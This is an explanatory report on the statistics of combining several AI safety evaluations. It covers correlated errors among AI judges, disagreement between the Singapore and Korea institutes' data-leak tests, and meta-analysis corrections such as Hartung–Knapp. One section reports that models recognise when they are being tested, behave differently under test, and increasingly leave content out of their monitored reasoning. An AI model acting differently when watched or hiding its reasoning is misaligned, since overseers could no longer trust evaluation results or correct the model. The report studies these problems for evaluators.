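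| Evaluations (k) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Ceiling | 10.00 | 2.50 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from three evaluators to nine adds less than half an independent evaluation's worth of information. Three evaluators with a correlation of 0.1 provide as much information as an unlimited number at 0.4. A board that can afford one more evaluation should therefore look for an evaluator with its own tasks and its own grader, even if a cheaper one is ready to rerun an existing test.

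The formula assumes that every pair of evaluators is equally correlated and every evaluation is equally precise. Real evaluations won't fit these assumptions neatly. In the office assistant's case, D is strongly correlated with A and weakly, if at all, with B and C.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

In the best-known measurement of this kind, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, one of which had a slightly different task. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority's label counted as correct.

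Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, then calculated the correlation between those records for all 36 pairs of models. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. With a correlation of 0.391, a panel of similar models could never count as more than about 2.6 votes, however large it was.

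The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main dataset's items, barely more than the 71.8% for its best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous wrong answers would have been extremely rare.

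Picking models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini (0.603), came from different companies. The effective number fell slightly, to 1.93 with one model per family and to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Statistical methods that gave better judges more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy.

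Replacing Kohli's models with newer, better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

Human panels did better in Kohli's comparison. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the human annotators' answers and got an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, roughly double the figure for the AI judges. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their majority answer counted as correct even if most of them had misread the sentence in the same way.

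Kohli measured AI graders on language tasks, and a safety evaluation involves much more than grading. There seems to be no published measurement of ρ between evaluating organisations such as METR, AISI and SecureBio. Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's result to set part of their scale, but call its transfer to audits "indicative, not established". The figure for organisations might be lower than Kohli's, since they differ in staff, tasks and methods, or as high or higher if they all use the same few models as graders.

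Someone could estimate ρ by giving each evaluator the same few hundred records of an assistant's work, some with deliberately planted leaks, and asking them to mark the records that contain a leak. The overlap in what they missed would give an estimate of ρ for detecting leaks, but not for choosing tasks or drawing out the model's abilities. Kohli's estimate settled down after about 200 items, so the exercise needn't be large. Until someone does this, a board should work out the effective number for a low, a middle and a high value of ρ and publish all three.

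*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that correlations between pairs can't determine how often all the evaluators are wrong together, so even a good estimate of ρ would leave this unknown. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is about 0.44, so two reviewers both miss a fault 4.9% of the time. Nine reviewers all miss a fault 4.6% of the time if the correlation arises because some faults are invisible to everyone, but 0.9% of the time if it arises because faults vary gradually in difficulty. Data on pairs would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires at least three evaluators marking the same records.

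### When the system recognises the test

Some errors affect every evaluator, even those who share no tools. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, none of the tests measure its everyday behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

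A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measure of whether models act on it, for which Anthropic examined their internal workings. Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the models look safer or less safe.

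A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it, so tests don't always make models look too safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared a test of whether a model respects warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

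The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

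Suppose that the office assistant leaks data in 12% of real tasks but only 8% of tests, because it recognises most tests and takes extra care in them. Whether there were four evaluators or forty, their results would scatter around 8%, and adding more evaluators would make the wrong answer look more certain. The formula for the effective number can't correct this, because it assumes that the errors average out to zero. Comparing the evaluators' results wouldn't expose the problem either, since they would agree.

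Test recognition weakens some claims more than others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A claim that one version is safer than another may therefore survive, while a claim about a precise rate, such as "fewer than 10%", is more doubtful. Failures also deserve more weight than good behaviour if the question is whether the system will ever do something. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI test in which the model affected real people. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of a simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

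Evaluators can look for recognition in the model's written reasoning, but this method is getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For instance, 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

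The more direct check, which OpenAI's researchers used, is to compare test results with records of real use. Usually only the developer has those records, so an evaluator who wants to rule out this shared error needs the developer's cooperation. A board may have to accept an evaluator with closer ties to the developer to get a better answer. If nobody has made the comparison, the board should say so beside any combined figure and should not treat agreement between evaluators as evidence that they don't share the error.

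### The office assistant, with D merged into A

D ran 200 tasks of its own, so it adds some evidence to A's. Together they found 16 leaks in 400 tasks, which is still 4%, and the simple interval narrows from 1.3%–6.7% to about 2.1%–5.9%. But the extra tasks can't show whether A's grader is too lenient.

Counting D as a separate evaluation can make the average worse. Suppose that A and D have a correlation of 0.9 and every other pair has a correlation of 0.1. The same sum of variances and covariances gives an effective number of 2.35 for all four evaluators and 2.5 without D. D mostly repeats A's result, so an equal-weighted average counts A's mistakes almost twice. If the other correlations stay at 0.1, counting D separately would help only if its correlation with A were below 0.7, which is unlikely for two tests with the same scripts and the same grader. The board should therefore merge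 D with A.

That leaves three evaluations, with leak rates of 4%, 9% and 20%. They count as 2.5 independent evaluations if ρ is 0.1, about 1.7 if it is 0.4 and 1.25 if it is 0.7. Pooling all the tasks still gives 9.25%, because A's grader scored half of them. Weighting the three evaluations equally instead gives an average of 11%, which is above the 10% limit in the company's claim.

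## How far evaluators of the same system disagree

With D merged into A, the office assistant has three outside results: leak rates of 4%, 9% and 20%. If they had been 8%, 9% and 10%, a board could expect a fourth evaluator to get a similar rate and might not need one. With results this far apart, a fourth could find almost any rate. The number of evaluators a board needs therefore depends largely on how much they disagree, which a single report can't show, however many tasks it covers.

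Direct measurements of disagreement between evaluators are scarce because two organisations must test the same system for the same danger and publish comparable numbers. The most detailed measurement comes from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea.

### Two institutes, the same scenarios

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), a January blog post, gives the first results, from 11 scenarios, of a joint test of how often AI agents leak sensitive data in routine work, with no attacker involved. An agent might have to onboard a new employee or handle a refund, using tools such as email, a database and a calendar. The participating institutes designed the scenarios together, and each ran them with its own software.

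For each task, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions. Correctness conditions covered whether the agent did the job, and safety conditions covered things like whether any email disclosed a password. An AI judge checked each run against the conditions. A run was fully correct if it met every correctness condition, and fully safe if it met every safety condition that applied.

Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each of three agents, for 660 runs in total. Agent A was a large closed-weight model, meaning its developer keeps the parameters private. Agent B was a large open-weight model, and agent C was a smaller open-weight model.

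| Agent (January) | Fully correct: Singapore | Fully correct: Korea | Fully safe: Singapore | Fully safe: Korea | Both: Singapore | Both: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.7% | 33.6% | 56.9% | 34.5% | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B | 39.1% | 11.5% | 35.5% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C | 8.2% | 0% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

Both institutes put the agents in the same order, but their rates were far apart. Singapore found A fully safe in 57% of runs and Korea in 35%, a gap of 22 points. The simple formula for one rate extends to a gap between two:

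margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With about 110 runs on each side, the margin is 13 points, so the gap is between roughly 10 and 35 points and chance is a poor explanation for it. Because both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios, the formula, if anything, overstates the margin for those scenarios. It doesn't show how large the gap would be on other scenarios.

The institutes attribute the gap to differences in the exercise set-up and the agent scaffolding (the harness), but they did not measure how much each contributed. The limit on run length is one possible cause. Agent C reached that limit in 41 of its 110 runs in Korea and 13 in Singapore, and the institutes note that their two ways of simulating a conversation may have used up turns at different rates.

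The apparent size of the disagreement also depends on what the evaluators count. Agent A met 84.1% of individual safety conditions in Singapore and 79.4% in Korea, a gap of under 5 points. Singapore's judge found 71 missed conditions in 47 runs, and Korea's found 81 in 72 runs. Agent A missed conditions about as often in both places, but in Korea the misses were spread over many more runs. One missed condition stops a run from being fully safe, so the gap is wider when whole runs are counted. Two evaluators of the office assistant could differ in the same way if one counted leaked items and the other counted tasks with a leak.

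Agreement between evaluators can also mislead. Agent C met 63.5% of its safety conditions in Singapore and 59.6% in Korea, but the Korean figure is based on only 47 conditions because in 82% of cases the agent never got far enough for the condition to apply. For example, a condition against leaking data in an email doesn't apply if the agent never sends the email.

### The second round

Baek, Noh and colleagues published the full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in June 2026. It covers 12 scenarios, six from each institute, and a different set of three agents. A and B are now large closed models and C is a large open one, so the two sets of figures can't be read as a trend.

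Each institute ran all 12 scenarios, again ten times per agent. Singapore used its own software with mocked or local tools, let the simulated user talk to the agent directly, and stopped a run after 60 steps. Korea built on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and connected some tools to live services. Korea's agents had to call the simulated user as a tool, and the limit was 150 messages, which doesn't convert exactly into steps. Both institutes used the same model as simulated user and as judge.

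Baek and colleagues report the two groups of scenarios separately. Adding them together gives these rates:

| Agent (June) | Fully correct: Singapore | Fully correct: Korea | Fully safe: Singapore | Fully safe: Korea | Both: Singapore | Both: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.3% | 55.8% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| B | 66.1% | 50.8% | 80.9% | 77.5% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| C | 57.1% | 46.7% | 46.4% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

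This time the institutes agree on safety to within four points for every agent. They still disagree on correctness, where Singapore ranks B first and A last while Korea ranks A first and C last. Only the 15-point gap between their scores for B is larger than chance would easily produce.

The two institutes also agree on safety in some individual scenarios. In one, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must keep confidential. Agent B met every safety condition at both institutes. Agents A and C met 43% and 47% of them in Singapore, and 58% and 57% in Korea. The two teams used separate software and found the same weakness in the same two agents, which is stronger evidence than either team's exact rate.

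Elsewhere, the evaluators' totals are similar because their differences on individual scenarios cancel out. On Singapore's six scenarios, agent C was both fully correct and fully safe in 23% of Singapore's runs and 27% of Korea's. But on one onboarding scenario, it achieved this in 8 of 10 runs in Korea and at most 4 of 10 in Singapore. With only ten runs each, chance may account for some of that difference.

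Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even when the tasks are the same. The two evaluations were only partly independent because they used the same scenarios, scoring conditions, simulated user and judge. Evaluators who had never spoken to each other would probably disagree more.

### AI graders and human graders

The institutes also had people check a tenth of the runs. In the January round, people disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of safety scores at both institutes. In the June round, they agreed with it on 99.3% of conditions in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. They still disagreed with the judge on at least one condition in about one in twelve of Singapore's checked runs.

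Most of the June disagreements were about how to read a condition. In one run, an agent had to summarise a project's issue reports without repeating the sensitive data in them. It read only the titles, so it never saw that data. The judge scored this as safe, but the human scored the condition as not applicable because the run had not tested the agent's ability to redact.

Evaluators can disagree more when the scoring rules are loose, as an earlier and larger exercise shows. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint test by an international network of government AI institutes. Nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and the UK, tested two agents for fraud and data leaks in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Two AI judges and human annotators marked each run pass or fail.

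Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. For example, when an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

An evaluator can't correct for an AI grader by assuming that it is always lenient by a fixed amount. The human annotators weren't fully reliable either. Seah and colleagues found that one annotator might see harm where another saw none, and that some forced a pass or a fail on cases that others marked as impossible to assess. The later Singapore–Korea work suggests that narrow factual conditions help a great deal, though its tasks were different and evaluators would have to write such conditions for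 every task.

### When one evaluator disagrees with itself

Some of the gap between two evaluators' results would exist even if one evaluator had run both tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools, 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 5.4 points.

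The runs varied because the agent did not do the same thing each time and the grader did not apply the same standard each time. For every task, the software asks an AI model to write a new list of what a good answer must contain, then asks a model to judge the agent's work against it. The 23 complete reruns can't show how much each source contributed. Separating the two would require grading one set of transcripts repeatedly.

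If each evaluation drew 95 new tasks from a large pool and the pass rate was 69%, scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Rerunning the same 95 tasks should produce less variation, because each task's difficulty stays the same. Scores on this benchmark varied at least as much, so keeping the task list fixed made them almost no more stable.

With a standard deviation of 5.4 points for a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or 7.6 points. About 95% of such differences would therefore fall within 15 points (1.96 × 7.6) by chance alone. If two organisations each ran LiveMCPBench once and published scores 12 points apart, the gap would be no reason to think they had done anything differently.

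Repeating the test reduces this kind of variation. With five independent runs, the standard deviation of the average would be 5.4/√5, or 2.4 points. In the cybersecurity half of the third joint exercise, the institutes gave two models ten attempts at each task. On a benchmark of 79 hacking exercises, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at any of those 45 would have been weak evidence of how reliably the model could solve it. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

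More runs can't remove a difference in results caused by different set-ups. In the January round of the Singapore–Korea test, each institute had about 110 runs per agent, and the 22-point gap for agent A remained. The next section estimates the between-evaluator variation, τ, which is the spread that would remain if every evaluator could repeat its test without limit.

It is hard to predict which differences in set-up will matter. In the cybersecurity tests, changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance and did not affect the other's. To find out whether a setting explains a gap between results, evaluators have to vary it and rerun the test.

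### What the public record shows

Outside such exercises, comparisons depend on what organisations publish. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and in 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result, so the published results can't show how far evaluators would disagree on those pairs.

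Where there was more than one report, the paper gives two figures for how often the results diverge, and they look contradictory.

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | How many | Share with scores more than 5% apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark, with more than one party reporting | about 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups with the same model, benchmark and metric, scored by several organisations | 181 | 51.9% (94 groups) |

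Both rows describe the same disagreements. A pair can have several metrics, such as accuracy and cost, and counts as divergent if any one diverges. There are far fewer groups than pairs, apparently because two organisations that use the same benchmark often don't publish the same metric. If so, most of the 900 pairs had no shared metric to compare and were counted as not divergent. For a board asking how often two organisations differ when they measure the same thing, 94 out of 181 is the better figure.

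"More than 5%" means that the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. This rule is rough because, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores sampling chance. If two evaluators each draw their own 200 tasks for a system with a true pass rate of 50%, their scores will be more than five points apart about a third of the time, even with identical methods. With 2,000 tasks each, this would almost never happen.

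For rare failures, the rule makes the opposite mistake. It treats failure rates of 1% and 5% as agreeing because they are four points apart, although one is five times the other. It would also treat the office assistant's rates of 4% from A and 9% from B as agreeing, since they differ by exactly five points.

Some of the 94 gaps may not be disagreements. The software that matches names can confuse two benchmarks, which would make results look further apart than they are. For the model listed as Llama 3.2, one organisation reported 20.9% on a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and a gap that wide suggests the organisations may have tested different sizes.

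The published results seldom help a reader find the cause of a disagreement. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. The corpus covers AI benchmarks of every kind, so the rate of disagreement among safety evaluations could be higher or lower.

### Bugs and real differences

The network of institutes learned early on that gaps between evaluators' results can have very different causes. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on two old public benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

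| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after comparing code | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The first GSM8K scores were 6.5 points apart, though Singapore and the US had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected these problems, the range shrank to 1.6 points.

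The SQuAD gap was larger and did not come from an error. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Each score was correct for the conditions that produced it.

A disagreement comes from a bug if the evaluator responsible would agree, after seeing the transcripts, that the test did not work as intended. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found several such bugs when they reran three models on 14 published benchmarks and compared the answers one by one. In one case, the official record contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. In another, the same recipe had selected different examples because rows in the underlying data had changed order. The right response to a bug is to fix it, rerun the test and replace the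 old result, noting what changed.

A disagreement is real if each test worked as its author intended and the conditions differed. A limit on words or tokens can be either a bug or a real condition. A word limit that cuts off a model halfway through a sum is a bug, but the token budget in the UK institute's hacking test was a real condition, because an attacker with more money can buy more tokens.

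If the difference is real, the next step is to check which conditions the claim covers. If it specifies a condition, tests under other conditions don't count. If it specifies none, and users will encounter the system under all the conditions tested, every result counts and the spread between them is part of the answer.

Some disagreements are about what counts as a failure. The judge in the Singapore–Korea test sometimes marked an agent as unsafe for opening a sensitive file, even if it disclosed nothing. That is a grading error if the scoring rules count only disclosure as a failure. If the rules don't cover this case, the evaluators have been measuring two different things under one name, and they need to agree on a definition and rescore their transcripts before anyone combines the results.

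If evaluators look for bugs only in the result that stands out, or only in the one the developer dislikes, they will find errors there and leave similar errors in the other results. The results will then move closer together without becoming more accurate. It is safer to check every evaluator's transcripts with equal care, including those from evaluators whose results already agree, and to decide whether something is an error before seeing how correcting it changes the score.

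### The office assistant, compared

The margin formula shows whether the three leak rates differ by more than chance.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A (with D) and B | 5 points | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| B and C | 11 points | 4.2 to 17.8 |
| A (with D) and C | 16 points | 10.1 to 21.9 |

All three intervals exclude zero, though the first only barely does. The board therefore asks the evaluators to look for a cause. They start by having each grader score a sample of transcripts from the other evaluators' runs. If the graders disagreed about the same transcript, the scoring would be at fault, but they give the same verdict on nearly every one. The remaining possible causes are the tasks and the set-up.

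The results differ because the simulated users behave differently. A's users ask for something once and accept a refusal. C's users press the assistant for details it has already declined to give, and most of C's 40 leaks come after the second or third request. B's tasks include some users of each kind. None of the evaluators made an error, and the company's claim doesn't specify how persistent its users are. Real offices have both kinds, so all three results stay in the analysis and k is still 3.

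## Why an average of two, three or four results is unreliable

The office assistant's three leak rates, 4%, 9% and 20%, average 11%. The reliability of that average depends on whether the evaluators all measured the same leak rate. If they did, their results differ only by chance, and running more tasks would bring them closer together. If each evaluator's tasks and simulated users led to a different underlying rate, the board has only three observations, however many tasks each evaluator ran.

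Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because most of their meta-analyses (analyses that combine several studies) are small. One sample of 22,453 meta-analyses had a median of three studies each (cited in IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014, *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*). The statisticians' methods also apply to AI if each evaluation is treated as a study. The calculations below use A's own 200 tasks and leave out D's, to avoid counting A's grader twice.

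### One true rate or several

Statisticians choose between two models. In the common-effect model, every evaluator measures the same true rate. Call evaluator i's result yᵢ and its number of tasks nᵢ. Its sampling variance, vᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/nᵢ, measures how much the result would vary by chance from one set of tasks to another. The combined rate is a weighted average, with more weight for results that vary less:

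combined rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/vᵢ

95% interval = combined rate ± 1.96 / √(Σ wᵢ)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the evaluators".

The random-effects model gives each evaluator a true rate of its own. These rates are spread around a mean, μ, with a standard deviation of τ, the between-evaluator variation. An evaluator's result can then miss μ for two reasons: chance in its tasks, and the difference between its own rate and the mean. The variances add, so the weights become

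wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

The rest of the formula stays the same. If τ is zero, the two models are identical. If τ is much larger than the sampling errors, every evaluator gets nearly the same weight, because even a very precise result is only one draw from the distribution of evaluators.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| Sampling variance (squared percentage points) | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
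| Weight in the common-effect model | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Weight in the random-effects model, with τ = 7 points | 35% | 34% | 31% |

The common-effect weights give a combined rate of 7.6% with an interval of 5.5% to 9.7%, which would clear the company. But A gets 59% of the weight only because it found the fewest leaks. The formula gives a lower rate a smaller sampling variance, and therefore more weight. Each evaluator ran 200 tasks, so if they shared one true rate, they should get equal weight. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies*, advise against these weights for yes-or-no outcomes. Counting every task equally avoids the problem and gives 66 leaks in 600 tasks, or 11%.

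The random-effects model assumes that the evaluators are a random sample of all possible evaluators, although a developer may have picked them. It also assumes that their true rates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Bender and colleagues note that this assumption is usually made without any justification. The evaluators of the office assistant used different simulated users, so their true rates almost certainly differ, and the random-effects model is still the better description.

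### Estimating τ from three numbers

The random-effects weights need a value for τ, which nobody knows. The most common way to estimate it comes from a 1986 paper by the statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird. The first step is to measure the total disagreement, Q, using the common-effect weights:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − combined rate)²

If all k evaluators shared one true rate, Q would be k − 1 on average. The DerSimonian–Laird method puts any excess down to differences between evaluators:

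τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

If the result is negative, the method sets τ to zero. For the office assistant, Q is 26.4, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone, and τ is 7.0 points.

That estimate depends heavily on which evaluators take part. With only two results, the formula subtracts both sampling variances from the squared gap between the results and halves the remainder to get τ². A and B alone would give a τ of 3.1 points, B and C alone 7.4, and A and C alone 11.1, more than three times the lowest figure.

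An interval for τ shows the same problem. The Q-profile interval contains every value of τ for which the observed disagreement would be neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For these three results, it runs from 3.6 to 51 points. The standard deviation of a set of percentages can't exceed 50 points, so the data put no useful upper limit on τ.

With few results, the estimate of τ can also be zero even when the true effects differ. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated thousands of pairs of medical trials whose true effects differed. When the differences were substantial, the estimate of τ was zero for 29% of pairs of 100-patient trials and 47% of pairs of 25-patient trials. When the differences were large, it was still zero for 15% and 29%, respectively.

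*Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) includes an example with three studies of a gene variant and juvenile arthritis. Three standard estimators all put τ, the spread between the studies' true effects, at zero. But the Q-profile interval for τ extended to values at which differences between the studies would account for 90% of the total variation. With only three studies, an estimate of zero is not good evidence that the studies agree.

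### Why the common interval is too narrow

After estimating τ, the DerSimonian–Laird method puts it into the weights and uses the same interval formula as before, with a multiplier of 1.96. For the office assistant, this gives a mean of 10.7% and an interval of 2.4% to 19.0%. The calculation treats 7.0 as the exact value of τ, although it could be 4 or 20. When the estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow, and readers can't tell this from the published result.

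IntHout and colleagues simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios, with a true average effect of zero, and counted how often the method wrongly found an effect. This happens when the 95% interval excludes the true value, which should occur 5% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across scenarios in which differences between studies made up 25% to 90% of the variation. It also includes the Hartung–Knapp correction, explained below.

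| Studies | DerSimonian–Laird, equal sizes | DerSimonian–Laird, one study ten times larger | Hartung–Knapp, equal sizes | Hartung–Knapp, one study ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–25% | 13.8–30.9% | 4.7–5.4% | 6.5–9.2% |
| 3 | 5.9–17.5% | 13.7–22.1% | 4.7–5.6% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 4 | 5.6–14.2% | 12.6–17.3% | 4.5–5.5% | 5.9–10.5% |
| 5 | 5.7–12.7% | 11.6–14.5% | 4.7–5.5% | 5.3–9.9% |

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested a case much like the office assistant's, with studies of equal size and a variance between them ten times the sampling variance. (The office assistant's estimated τ² is 49 squared points and its average sampling variance is 4.7.) The conventional 95% interval contained the true mean only 82.1% of the time with three studies, 88.3% with five and 92.1% with ten. A board that took the 2.4% to 19.0% interval at face value would think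 the risk of missing the true mean was 1 in 20, when it was closer to 1 in 6.

These errors have probably affected published medical research. IntHout and colleagues recalculated 689 meta-analyses from the 2012 issues of the Cochrane Database, a leading collection of medical reviews. Of these, 315 had shown a statistically significant effect under the DerSimonian–Laird method, and 79 of the 315, a quarter, were no longer significant after the Hartung–Knapp correction. Nobody can tell how many of the 79 were false positives, since the true effects are unknown.

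### The Hartung–Knapp correction

Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed the correction around 2000, and Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman arrived at it independently. It changes two things. It estimates the uncertainty of the mean from how far apart the results actually are, by multiplying the old variance by

q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ)² / (k − 1)

where the weights are the random-effects ones and μ is the estimated mean. It also replaces 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the chance that a handful of results lie closer together than they usually would. That number depends on k − 1, the degrees of freedom, which is how many independent differences the k results contain.

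If all the evaluators have equal weight, the formula simplifies to

mean ± t × s / √k

where s is the standard deviation of the k results themselves. The s includes both τ and the sampling error, so nobody has to separate them. The half-width of the interval is then a fixed multiple of s:

| Results (k) | t | Half-width, in multiples of s | Half-width if s is 8.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 74 points |
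| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 20 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 13 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 10 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 6 points |

A third result narrows the confidence interval far more than any later one. It cuts the half-width by 72%, while going from five results to ten cuts it by 42%. With only two evaluators, the interval is almost always too wide to use unless their results happen to agree very closely.

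The wider Hartung–Knapp intervals are accurate when the studies are of similar size. In Partlett and Riley's case with three studies, they contained the true mean 94.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% for conventional intervals. When the three studies were a mixture of large and small, coverage fell to 85.3%, compared with 73.6% for conventional intervals. Evaluations with very different numbers of tasks will probably have some of this problem, but it shrinks when τ is much larger than the sampling errors, because the studies then have nearly equal weights.

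Official bodies have started to switch from DerSimonian–Laird to Hartung–Knapp. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion on weaning, *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, made this change to its planned method because it often had only a few studies and their results disagreed strongly.

### When two clear results make an unclear one

With two results, the corrected interval's half-width is 6.35 times the gap between them, whatever the size of the tests. Suppose two new evaluators each run 200 tasks with the office assistant and find leak rates of 2% and 6%. Their separate intervals end at 3.9% and 9.3%, so each result alone supports the company's claim that the rate is below 10%. The gap is 4 points, so the combined interval is 4% plus or minus 25 points. That extends well above 10%, so the combined result doesn't support the claim.

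In medicine, two trials can both find a statistically significant effect and still give a combined result too uncertain to show one. Bender and colleagues describe two trials of belatacept, a drug for kidney-transplant patients, that both found a significant benefit on one outcome, severe loss of kidney function. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the combined result was so wide that it included the possibility of no benefit. Friede and colleagues analysed two trials of a treatment against organ rejection in children. Both results were significant, but the interval for the combined odds ratio (the odds of rejection with the treatment divided by the odds without it) ran from 0 to 129.

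*Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example. Two trials of antibiotics for sore throat both clearly favoured the antibiotic, but the Hartung–Knapp interval for their combined result ran from a 59-million-fold reduction in the odds to a 258,000-fold increase.

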